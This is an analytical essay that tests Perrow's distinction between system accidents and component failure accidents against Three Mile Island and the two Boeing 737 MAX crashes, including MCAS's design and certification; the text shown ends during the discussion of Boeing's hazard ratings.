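# System accidents and component failures in automation disasters: the 737 MAX, Uber's Tempe crash and Knight Capital

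## Perrow's distinction and how to test a disaster against it

Three kinds of automated system failed disastrously between 2012 and 2019. In August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, ran up a ruinous loss in under an hour. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The right response to each disaster depends on whether it was inevitable, given the kind of system it happened in, or whether people could have prevented it. If a kind of system is bound to have accidents, more careful staff will not solve the problem, and the options are to rebuild the system, shrink it or give it up. If the accident was preventable, somebody's work fell short, and better work, or a penalty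 for bad work, is a sensible remedy.

The vocabulary for this question comes largely from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled that his work on the subject began in 1979, when he was asked for a position paper on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He came to think that the plant's structure had contributed a good deal to the accident. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* set out the argument, which is now called normal accident theory.

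### Components, complexity and coupling

Perrow assumes that nothing people build is perfect, so any part of a system may fail. Perrow (1999), the revised edition of *Normal Accidents*, sorts the parts into six categories: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. A badly written procedure or an inattentive operator therefore counts as a failed component, just as a cracked bolt does.

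Most failures do little harm. As the podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes it, Perrow uses "accident" only for an event that damages a system beyond further use. He calls the event an "incident" if a shutdown or another remedy saves the system.

A component failure accident happens when one or more parts fail and the damage follows a sequence that people had anticipated, or easily could have. Perrow's example is a crane operator who sees the cable give way above a boiler. The operator may be unable to do anything, but can tell what will happen next. A system accident happens when several failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated. The interaction bypasses the safeguards and confuses the operators.

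Two properties make a system prone to such baffling accidents. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Perrow describes a tanker on the Mississippi that grazed a sunken wreck. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. The designers had not intended any connection between the tank and the engine room, and the crew had no way of knowing that a slight jolt had created one.

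The other property is tight coupling, which means there is no slack between parts, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks, everyone understands why. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions and aircraft among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and suggests global financial markets as a recent addition. Such systems are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to deliberate, but complexity requires discretion on the spot because only the people nearest the trouble can work out what it is. Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both at once.

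Perrow would expect system accidents in aviation and finance, but a particular crash or trading loss could still be a component failure accident. Even in complex systems most interactions are simple, and *Accidents, Normal* describes component failure accidents as vastly more frequent than system accidents. Component failure is therefore the more likely classification before the evidence in a given case is examined.

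### Three Mile Island

The plant had two loops of cooling water. The primary loop carried heat out of the reactor core to the secondary loop, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. *Book Review*, an account of Perrow's book written for a course at Ohio University, describes what happened on 28 March 1979. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the secondary water, and the secondary loop's pumps stopped, probably because of a false signal. Emergency pumps started as they should have, but closed valves blocked their flow. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed. With nothing removing the heat, pressure rose in the primary loop and opened a relief valve, which should soon have closed again but stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that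 it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. These four failures occurred within thirteen seconds.

The valve stood open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant. The operators saw the water rising in the pressurizer, a surge tank that needs a cushion of steam at the top. Fearing it would fill completely, they cut back the emergency water injection, as they had been trained to do. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, so they did not know that the core was becoming uncovered. More than half of it melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

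Three of the four failures had happened before, and the staff could have handled any one of the four easily, but the combination defeated them. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, quotes a supervisor's testimony that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". The operators kept explaining strange readings as familiar faults, as people do, and some of the instruments really were faulty.

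### How strictly Perrow applied the term

Perrow himself classed very few disasters as system accidents. In *Accidents, Normal* he reviewed the best-known disasters since his book: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He concluded that none of them was truly a system accident, because in every case designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and the accident was clearly avoidable. In the purest system accident, he wrote, there is no production pressure (pressure from schedule, cost or competition that leads people to accept more risk) and "no one did anything seriously wrong".

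His 2012 essay applied the same standard to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. In a normal accident, he wrote, everybody tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. The utility that ran Fukushima had just admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow thought complexity and coupling had aided the disaster but had not caused it. He had separated the categories less clearly before. The summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Perrow, 2011) mentions Fukushima as an example of the disaster that "normal" accidents bring. The utility's admissions came a year after that article and may explain the change. If so, the right label for a disaster can depend on what investigators later learn about the people who ran the system.

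Perrow gave three reasons why component failure accidents, though preventable, keep happening in systems that can kill hundreds of people. Production pressure is the most familiar. The captain of the tanker Torrey Canyon took a short cut through the Scilly Isles to save about six hours, because missing the tide at his port would have delayed him five days. He met fishing boats, turned too late and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Production pressure also raises the risk of system accidents, because it multiplies the small failures that can later interact.

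Another reason is that the people who investigate accidents often have an interest in the result. They tend to blame operators first, since retraining an operator costs a company far less than rebuilding a plant. Babcock and Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, maintained that one valve had failed and that the operators then did not follow procedure. Hindsight distorts even honest inquiries. Federal inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas leak there, and afterward called it an accident waiting to happen.

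Lastly, the people who profit from a risk may not be the ones who bear it. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading the currencies it collected as premiums than by insuring carefully. It cut its staff of property inspectors and took on riskier properties to bring in more premiums. The trading gains covered the company's extra losses, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

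### What "inevitable" and "preventable" can mean

Perrow calls an accident "normal" if a type of system can be expected to produce it over a long run of operation, even if it is rare. Dying is normal, he remarks in the book, though each of us does it only once. Much of the argument for his claim rests on the number of ways failures can combine. A 2010 report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, observes that one standard method of risk analysis examines how each component might fail, one at a time. This catches a fair share of component failure accidents, but there are too many combinations for it to cover. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, according to its staff, and even a thousand valves make 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four.

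Nearly all such combinations are harmless, and each harmful one is extremely unlikely, but there are many of them and plants run for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has a one in a thousand chance of a system accident each year. Over thirty years, it has about a 3% chance of at least one, and a hundred such plants have about a 95% chance of at least one between them over the same period (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

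So no single accident can prove or refute the theory. An accident at a complex, tightly coupled plant may still be a simple component failure, and if system accidents are rare, we should expect a decade to pass without one. Evidence has to come from comparing many systems, as Wolf and Berniker did in a study of petroleum plants that Perrow cites in support. Complexity and coupling also do not cause an accident on their own. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary, points out that they are standing conditions, while an accident is an event, so something must still set it off. For a single disaster, we can only ask which of Perrow's two descriptions fits it better.

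"Preventable" is the more slippery word, because people use it in at least three senses:

- **Preventable in hindsight:** some step would have averted the event.
- **Preventable by foresight:** the people involved could have known of that step beforehand.
- **Preventable by design:** a different system, or no system at all, would have ruled out the whole class of accidents.

Almost every accident is preventable in hindsight. A relief valve that closed properly would have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, notes that engineers could build a nearly perfect valve for ten million dollars to prevent that sequence of events, but they could not build every other component to that standard, so they would have to know in advance which one mattered.

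When Perrow calls a system accident inevitable, he means that nobody could have prevented it by foresight. He still thought it could be prevented by design, and he wanted societies to redesign some dangerous systems, shrink others and abandon the worst. Much of the arguing after a disaster comes from confusing these two senses of "preventable", usually by moving from "this step would have saved them" to "they should have taken it".

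### Two objections

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has made the most sustained case against the theory. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he argued that it covers only a tiny class of accidents, that its concepts are so poorly defined that the limits of that class are unclear, and that it has little to offer policy.

The charge that Perrow's categories are vague has some merit. The SINTEF report applied them to a head-on train collision at Åsta in Norway. A single error was enough to cause the collision, because the line had one track and no automatic train control. People had warned of such an accident, and a similar one had happened in 1975. This suggests a component failure. Yet the report could also make a case for a system accident, because traffic controllers had no effective way to reach the train crew, which left a train running on its own in a tightly coupled system.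 The report also examined a 2004 gas blow-out on Snorre A, an offshore platform that had seemed only moderately complex but became far more complex once the crew lost control of the well. If complexity can rise during an accident, one cannot determine it simply from a chart of industries.

Downer, who has a separate theory of accidents that arise from reasonable but false engineering beliefs, replies that the normal accident is an ideal type. Borderline cases do not abolish the category, and a small category can still be important. This seems right, but it helps less when the dispute is about Three Mile Island, the model case itself. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concluded that it was not, and that management failures readily explain it.

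Perrow's own 1981 article contains considerable evidence for Hopkins's view. The type of relief valve that stuck at Three Mile Island had already failed at least eleven times at other plants. In one of those failures, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, the valve stuck open and the operators cut back the water injection, much as happened later at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and the core escaped damage. A Babcock and Wilcox engineer investigated and urged the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. His memo passed between departments, and the warning went out only after Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had independently described the dangerous sequence in a report that reached the federal regulator in November 1977. At Three Mile Island, three auxiliary feedwater pumps had been out of service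 for two weeks, in breach of federal regulations.

Perrow answers that these became warnings only in retrospect. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. Experts at Babcock and Wilcox disagreed in good faith about whether operators should keep the injection running. The new instructions the company issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company moved them back towards the old ones. So operators who had the memo might still not have known what to do.

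That defends the operators well but the manufacturer less well, because the manufacturer had already seen most of the sequence happen. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that people at all levels of the company running the plant do not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow adds that such an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. He may be right, but Three Mile Island is not evidence for that claim. The accident illustrates how a system accident unfolds, but it is a doubtful example of one that nobody could have foreseen.

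*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, the practice of adding backups, and that it is among the least effective. The paper accepts his view that complexity and tight coupling raise risk, as well as his complaint about redundancy. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also substitute harmless materials for hazardous ones, fit interlocks, remove needless complexity and loosen the coupling. These measures can prevent whole classes of accidents without anyone predicting each path to disaster, just as shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking.

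This description of Perrow is too harsh, at least by the time of *Accidents, Normal*. There he recommends simpler and looser designs, and he complains that pools of spent fuel are put on top of nuclear plants without any engineering need. His main disagreement with Dulac and colleagues is that they think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while he expects a heavy loss of efficiency that owners will refuse to accept. On either view, an accident can be unforeseeable to the people running a system yet preventable by the people who choose its design.

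### Four questions for a disaster

Perrow gave definitions but no procedure for classifying single events. The four questions in the table are one interpretation of those definitions, and he might have worded them differently.

| Question | Answer that suggests a system accident | Answer that suggests a component failure accident | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed, and did the failures arise independently? | Several things, for unrelated reasons | One thing, or several with a common origin | Four failures, largely unrelated |
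| Was the interaction foreseeable? | No | Yes, and often somebody had foreseen it | Disputed; Davis-Besse came close |
| Could operators understand and stop it in time? | No, the events baffled them | They could understand it, though perhaps too late to act | Not for more than two hours |
| Had anyone done something seriously wrong? | No, only ordinary slips | Often | Disputed; the manufacturer sent no warning |

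The answers may conflict, and they do not deserve equal weight. Foreseeability matters most. Perrow allowed in 1981 that a normal accident can have a single source if the events that follow are unanticipated, so a short list of failures does not rule one out. Repetition is strong evidence against one. Downer reasons that if billions of unlikely combinations could each cause a system to fail, the same combination should hardly ever occur twice. Cargo doors on the DC-10 airliner blew open three times, after repeated warnings, and the third time everyone on board died. Perrow's book discusses the DC-10 door among its examples, but Downer reclassifies those accidents as component failures because they all depended on one latch.

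An accident in which the operators cannot tell what is happening, even while they have time to act, suggests a system accident. Their helplessness is weaker evidence than it looks, because people below a bursting dam are helpless too, and a dam is one of Perrow's standard examples of a simple system.

Wrongdoing is the hardest thing to judge fairly. Perrow warned that most operator errors count as errors only after someone has worked out how the accident happened, and the same is true of many decisions by managers and engineers. Calling a decision seriously wrong requires evidence of what the person knew or had been told at the time.

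## How the two 737 MAX flights were lost

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in under five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit farmland on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The events on board mainly help answer two of the four questions: what failed, and whether the pilots could understand the problem and stop it in time.

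### The trim system and MCAS

An airliner has a small horizontal wing at its tail, called the stabilizer, with hinged surfaces called elevators along its rear edge. Pulling back on the control column moves the elevators and raises the nose. Holding the column back for long is tiring, so the pilot trims the aircraft, tilting the whole stabilizer until the aircraft keeps its attitude with no force on the column. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, so if it is badly out of trim it can overpower them.

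On the 737 MAX, an electric motor turns a screw that tilts the stabilizer. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, gives the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, where 0 is fully nose-down, 4 is neutral and 17 is nose-up.

Pilots normally run the motor with thumb switches on the control wheel. If the motor malfunctions, they can cut its power with either of two cutout switches on the console between the seats. That stops all automatic trim but also disables the thumb switches. The pilots must then move the stabilizer by turning a trim wheel beside the console, which is connected to it by cables. Moving the stabilizer one degree takes about fifteen turns.

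MCAS, a function of the flight control computers, was meant to make the control column feel heavier as the aircraft approached a stall, when the wing meets the air too steeply to keep producing enough lift. A vane on each side of the nose measures this angle, called the angle of attack. Only one of the two flight control computers could command MCAS at a time, and it used only the vane on its own side. The left computer took charge when the aircraft was powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. One faulty vane could therefore activate MCAS while the other was reading correctly.

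MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed. It then trimmed the nose down at 0.27 degrees per second, three times the usual rate for automatic trim with the flaps up. According to *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model* (David, Momoh and colleagues, 2026), a single activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes just over nine seconds at that rate.

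In a real approach to a stall, the angle would then fall and MCAS would return the stabilizer to roughly its earlier position. With a false reading, the measured angle stayed high. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switches, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches, from wherever the stabilizer was. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If they trimmed only part of the way, each activation added to the nose-down trim left from the last one.

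Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS, although it would have stopped other automatic nose-down trim. Every 737 has switches that interrupt the trim motor when it moves the stabilizer against the pilot's column input. MCAS had to trim nose-down near a stall, when a pilot would be pulling back, so Boeing modified the switches on the first officer's side to let it continue.

### Lion Air 610

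The day before the crash, engineers in Bali replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor after several flights with faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high. A test on installation should have exposed the error, but David and colleagues list the lack of proper testing among the Lion Air failures.

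The aircraft then flew to Jakarta with a different crew from the one that later died in the crash. Soon after takeoff the captain's column began to shake, which is the warning for an approaching stall, and once the flaps were up the nose-down trimming began. An additional pilot was in the observer's seat. Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues suggest in *The Skill Assumption* that he had time to see that the trim was the greatest threat because he was not busy controlling the aircraft. He told the pilots to use the cutout switches, and they trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

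After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for the elevator system had come on. He left out the shaking column and the use of the cutout switches. Mechanics in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed but left the sensor in place. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), links the incomplete entry to the failure to repair the aircraft.

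The next morning's crew faced the same symptoms but had not been told what had worked the night before. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds, and the captain trimmed it back up. They extended the flaps again, which happened to switch MCAS off, and then retracted them, which reactivated it. Over several minutes, the captain countered more than twenty activations with his thumb switch and kept the aircraft under control.

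He never used the cutout switches. Van Paassen and colleagues describe what else the crew were dealing with. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, and the crew were discussing whether to turn back while arranging with air traffic control where to hold. An automated voice warned once about the bank angle. Other warnings indicated that the aircraft was flying too slowly when it was flying fast.

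Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back in shorter presses. Each MCAS activation now added more nose-down trim than he removed, and the aircraft dived into the sea. KNKT attributed the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for an undisclosed system. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) reports that the committee listed nine contributing factors. She describes Boeing as the catalyst but says the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

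### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in all. The aircraft's left vane worked normally until just after liftoff, when its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second. The right vane never showed more than 15.3. The captain's column began to shake, and five minutes later the aircraft hit the ground.

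The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on, but the autopilot was using the same false data. It calculated a minimum safe speed far above the real one and lowered the nose to reach it. During this time the crew retracted the flaps. After about half a minute the autopilot disconnected itself, and four seconds later MCAS activated for the first of four times.

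| MCAS activation | Time since the vane failed | Stabilizer position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 min 16 s | 4.6 to 2.1 | Ran for nine seconds; the captain then trimmed up for two seconds, to 2.3 |
| Second | 1 min 38 s | 2.3 to about 0.4 | The captain interrupted it and trimmed up for nine seconds, back to 2.3 |
| Third | 1 min 59 s | Stayed at 2.3 | No effect, because the crew had cut the motor's power |
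| Fourth | 4 min 37 s | 2.3 to 1.0 | The crew had restored power; the aircraft went into its final dive |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches during the captain's second, longer trim input. The captain agreed, and they cut power to the trim motor 38 seconds after MCAS had first activated. The switches worked, and MCAS's third activation did not move the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was at 2.3 units when they cut the power, down from 4.6 before MCAS first activated. The captain's nine seconds of trimming had reversed the second activation but left most of the first in place.

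The crew now had to hold the nose up by force, pulling on the column with an average of 94 pounds over the next two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when one let go. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and a loud clacking began as the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Its speed settled between 360 and 375 knots.

When the captain asked whether the trim was working, the first officer said no and offered to try it by hand. A few seconds later he reported that this did not work either. Returning the stabilizer to 4.6 units would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel, and at that speed he could not turn it. When the stabilizer is set nose-down and the pilots hold the elevators up against it, the air pushing on the tail puts a heavy load on the screw that the wheel turns. For the same elevator position, the load rises with the square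 of the speed, so it is about a quarter higher at 370 knots than at 332, the speed when the crew cut the power.

The aircraft had nevertheless climbed to about 6,200 feet above the airport, and the crew had asked to return. Then the captain said that pitching up together was not enough, and told the first officer to "put them up". The cockpit recorder picked up a click like the cutout switches going back on. The thumb switches worked again, and the captain pressed them briefly twice. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots.

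### Several alarms from one reading

Boeing expected pilots to treat a faulty MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known failure with a short checklist that they learn by heart. To use the checklist, they first had to recognize that this was what they were facing, and several other systems were responding to the same bad vane. EAIB traces most of them:

- **Stall warning:** the captain's column shook, and his display marked his current speed as dangerously low.
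- **Airspeed and altitude:** the air-data computer uses the angle of attack to correct its pressure measurements, so the captain's speed and altitude read too low. Messages that the two sides disagreed probably appeared on both pilots' displays.
- **Yaw damper:** this system steadies the aircraft from side to side. The false angle weakened it, and the aircraft rocked gently for the rest of the flight.
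- **Engine thrust:** a computer found the left and right airspeeds too far apart and stopped sending thrust targets. Thrust stayed at the takeoff setting, and the only sign was that the word "ARM" remained on the display when it should have changed to "N1".

The computers accepted the reading because it was electrically normal. They would have marked it as failed if the voltage had been wrong or the angle beyond the vane's mechanical stops, but 74.5 degrees was within them. The air-data computer also received a signal that the vane's heater had failed, but it stored a fault code and continued to pass on the angle as valid.

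A message warning that the two vanes disagreed did not appear on the Ethiopian aircraft. The display software had mistakenly tied it to an optional indicator that only about a fifth of airlines had bought. The message might have pointed to the cause sooner, although its procedure at the time required no action from the crew. The closest warning the pilots got was a light for the left vane's heater. Four minutes into the emergency, both pilots read the words "left alpha vane" aloud from the panel, but the light did not indicate that this vane was also controlling the trim.

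By the middle of the flight, the shaking column indicated that the aircraft was too slow, while the clacking indicated that it was too fast. The alarms also required different procedures, neither of which deals with the trim. For a stall warning, pilots first disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust and lower the nose. For unreliable airspeed, they set a fixed nose-up attitude and a fixed thrust.

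The checklist for a runaway stabilizer begins with the condition "Uncommanded stabilizer trim movement occurs continuously." Van Paassen and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, MCAS did not meet it. In the failure pilots had learned about, a switch sticks while the pilot is trimming, and the stabilizer keeps moving in the same direction after the pilot lets go. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, with pauses in between, and in the opposite direction from the pilot's trimming. It was also normal for the trim wheels to turn by themselves, because another automatic system on the 737, called speed trim, often moves the stabilizer for several seconds during ordinary manual flight.

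Van Paassen and colleagues explain the difficulty using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human behavior into skills, rules and reasoning. A checklist learned by heart is a rule. Pilots can apply it at once, but only when they notice a cue they have practiced recognizing. No pilot had practiced recognizing MCAS, so the crews had to reason their way to the right checklist, which is slow even without other alarms. The paper analyzes the two accidents and includes no experiment on pilots, but its explanation fits the Lion Air flight, where the captain dealt correctly with every burst of trim for several minutes without treating the bursts as one fault.

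### The dispute over the Ethiopian vane

EAIB suspected a production fault. The aircraft had shown erratic altitude and vertical speed readings from 3 December 2018, eighteen days after delivery, and had electrical trouble in the days before the crash. Investigators who walked along the runway found no dead bird or piece of the vane. EAIB also complained that tests by Collins Aerospace, the sensor's maker, had left out many kinds of electrical fault.

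France's accident investigation bureau (BEA) and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed a bird for the sensor failure. The BEA relied on the manufacturer's wind-tunnel tests and modeling, which found that only an impact fit the data. On this account, something struck the vane, broke part of it off and tore the wires of its heater. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), a republished Seattle Times article, adds that an eagle had disabled an engine of another airliner leaving the same airport about three months earlier. The NTSB also objected that the Ethiopian team had not searched the taxiway beneath the point where the sensor failed.

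EAIB's own description of the system supports a bird strike. The heater warning comes on three to five seconds after the current drops, and it came on four seconds after the angle-of-attack reading went wrong, so the heater and the reading failed at almost the same moment. The vane's shaft also drives two separate electrical sensors, one for the stall-warning computer and one for the air-data computer, and both began to give false values together. A blow to the vane explains all of this, while an electrical fault would have to affect three circuits in the same instant and still leave signals that looked valid. The earlier faults in December do not fit an electrical cause well either, since they were brief and the log shows no repeat after 10 December.

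The dispute makes little difference to the first of the four questions, because in Perrow's terms a defective sensor and a bird strike are each the failure of one part. The false airspeed, the shaking column, the stuck thrust and the MCAS activations all followed from the vane's failure, so none was an independent failure.

More people made mistakes in the Lion Air case. A repair shop miscalibrated the sensor, the installation test did not catch it, and a captain wrote an incomplete log entry. Each mistake was a separate missed chance to catch the same bad sensor, and the mistakes did not combine in any unusual way. In this respect, both accidents look like component failures.

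One part of the Ethiopian flight was closer to Perrow's idea of a system accident. The false angle reading kept the engines at takeoff thrust, and the plane sped up until the pilots could not turn the wheel that served as a backup for the trim motor. They had little chance of noticing this connection as it developed. One failure had spread through several systems, which Perrow's definition allows if nobody anticipated the path.

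### Whether better-trained crews would have saved the aircraft

Soon after the crashes, several writers argued that the pilots could have saved both aircraft by following their training for a runaway stabilizer. The BEA and the NTSB made a narrower claim when they criticized the Ethiopian report. According to AviationPros, both agencies accepted that MCAS was a major cause but objected that the EAIB named no others. The EAIB's statement of probable cause, reprinted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, mentions only the repeated nose-down inputs and the false reading that caused them.

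The BEA criticized the crew's actions both before and after MCAS activated. When the control column started to shake, the crew should have disconnected the automatic thrust and left the autopilot off. They lowered the nose but left the automatic thrust on, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that either pilot noticed the messages about airspeed. Later the captain trimmed too little, and neither pilot reduced the thrust, even after the overspeed warning.

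The BEA's strongest point is about thrust. If the crew had followed the airspeed checklist, they would have set the engines to 80% instead of leaving them at about 94%, and the aircraft would have accelerated more slowly. The first officer might then have been able to turn the trim wheel. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, told the Seattle Times that the excessive speed essentially ruled out recovery.

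The crew also needed to follow the steps in order, bringing the nose back up with the thumb switches before cutting power to the trim motor. Pilots in the BEA's simulator sessions found it instinctive to trim until the column felt light, though they recognized that trimming so much was uncommon in normal flight.

Unlike the Lion Air crew, the Ethiopian pilots had been told about MCAS. About a week after the first crash, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the information through a tablet system, but the BEA notes that the system could not show whether pilots had understood it. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, found it "stunning" that the airline had not given its crews specific training for such an emergency.

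There are good replies to this. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on the flight, pointed out how little detail the bulletin gave after a crash that had killed everyone on board. The bulletin did not mention that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so the crew had no reason to think that raising them was dangerous. Simulator practice might have helped less than Guzzetti suggests, because simulators at the time could not reproduce the forces. Van Paassen and colleagues report that after the crashes, the motors that provide the feel of the trim in 737 simulators needed a significant upgrade. The captain was also not a poor pilot by the usual measures. He had passed a proficiency check in a MAX simulator five months earlier with a grade of "very good".

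The Lion Air aircraft was in one way the easier of the two to save. The captain kept it under control for several minutes, and using the cutout switches at almost any point in that time would probably have saved it. The previous night's flight is strong evidence that a crew could do this, but that crew had a third pilot with nothing else to do. They do not seem to have understood the fault any better. Their captain's log entry described speed, altitude and elevator problems but did not mention the trim.

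Better training would probably have improved the odds on both flights, especially in the first two minutes of the Ethiopian one, but it is much less likely that it would have made the aircraft acceptably safe. Three crews faced a faulty vane and MCAS together, and only the one with an extra pilot landed. Three flights are too few to give a reliable rate, but airlines could not have tolerated anything close to two losses in three. Investigators can reasonably list the crew's omissions as causes, as the BEA did, without concluding that the next crew would have avoided them.

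The answer to the third question is therefore mixed. All three crews had the means to stop MCAS, at least at first, but none fully understood what was happening, and the Lion Air crews had never heard of the system. The crews' confusion is weaker evidence of a system accident than the operators' confusion at Three Mile Island, which came from a combination of failures that nobody on site had put together before. MCAS responded as programmed to the angle it received. Its designers could have explained that behavior to a pilot in a few sentences, but Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

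## How MCAS was designed and certified

MCAS began as a small correction for a maneuver that airline passengers never experience. In 2011, Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits so low that the old engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and farther forward. This made the aircraft tend to pitch up further at a high angle of attack. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to test a steep turn at high speed. In that turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance decrease, but the rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried attaching small metal vanes to the wings, and when these did not solve the problem, it turned to software.

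The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They criticize Boeing severely throughout but quote its internal emails and test records at length, so readers can often judge the evidence for themselves.

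### The 2016 redesign

The first version of MCAS could act only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. A faulty vane could not have activated this version in an ordinary climb, because the g-force would have been too low.

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. An aircraft slowing gradually towards a stall does not produce a high g-force, so the new version had to activate without one. The stabilizer also has to move farther at low speed to have the same effect, because air flows past it more slowly. Boeing therefore raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

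Both changes were reasonable ways to fix the handling problem. But MCAS originally activated only when two readings were unusual, and after the changes a single broken vane could activate it on an ordinary flight, with much more force.

Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, a refueling tanker for the US Air Force. The tanker's version used at least two vanes, had limited power, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and could be stopped by pulling back on the column. Stopping it that way would not have suited the MAX, where MCAS had to work against a pilot's pull, but the second vane and the limit of one movement would have been much easier to copy.

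### How Boeing rated the hazard

Before certification, a manufacturer works out what could go wrong with each function and rates the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and what backups it needs. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations to the FAA, Boeing rated a full unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The House committee's documents show that Boeing gave more severe ratings to a similar failure during a steep turn.

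| Situation | Boeing's rating | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation in normal flight | Major | Less control or more work for the crew |
| Activation in a steep turn, with a reaction in about four seconds | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with possible serious injuries |
| The same, with a reaction after more than ten seconds | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft |

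Boeing based the first rating partly on sessions in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer directly, at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have, and watched how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose dropping. The column did not shake and no airspeed or altitude messages appeared, because the simulation did not include a faulty vane. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause.

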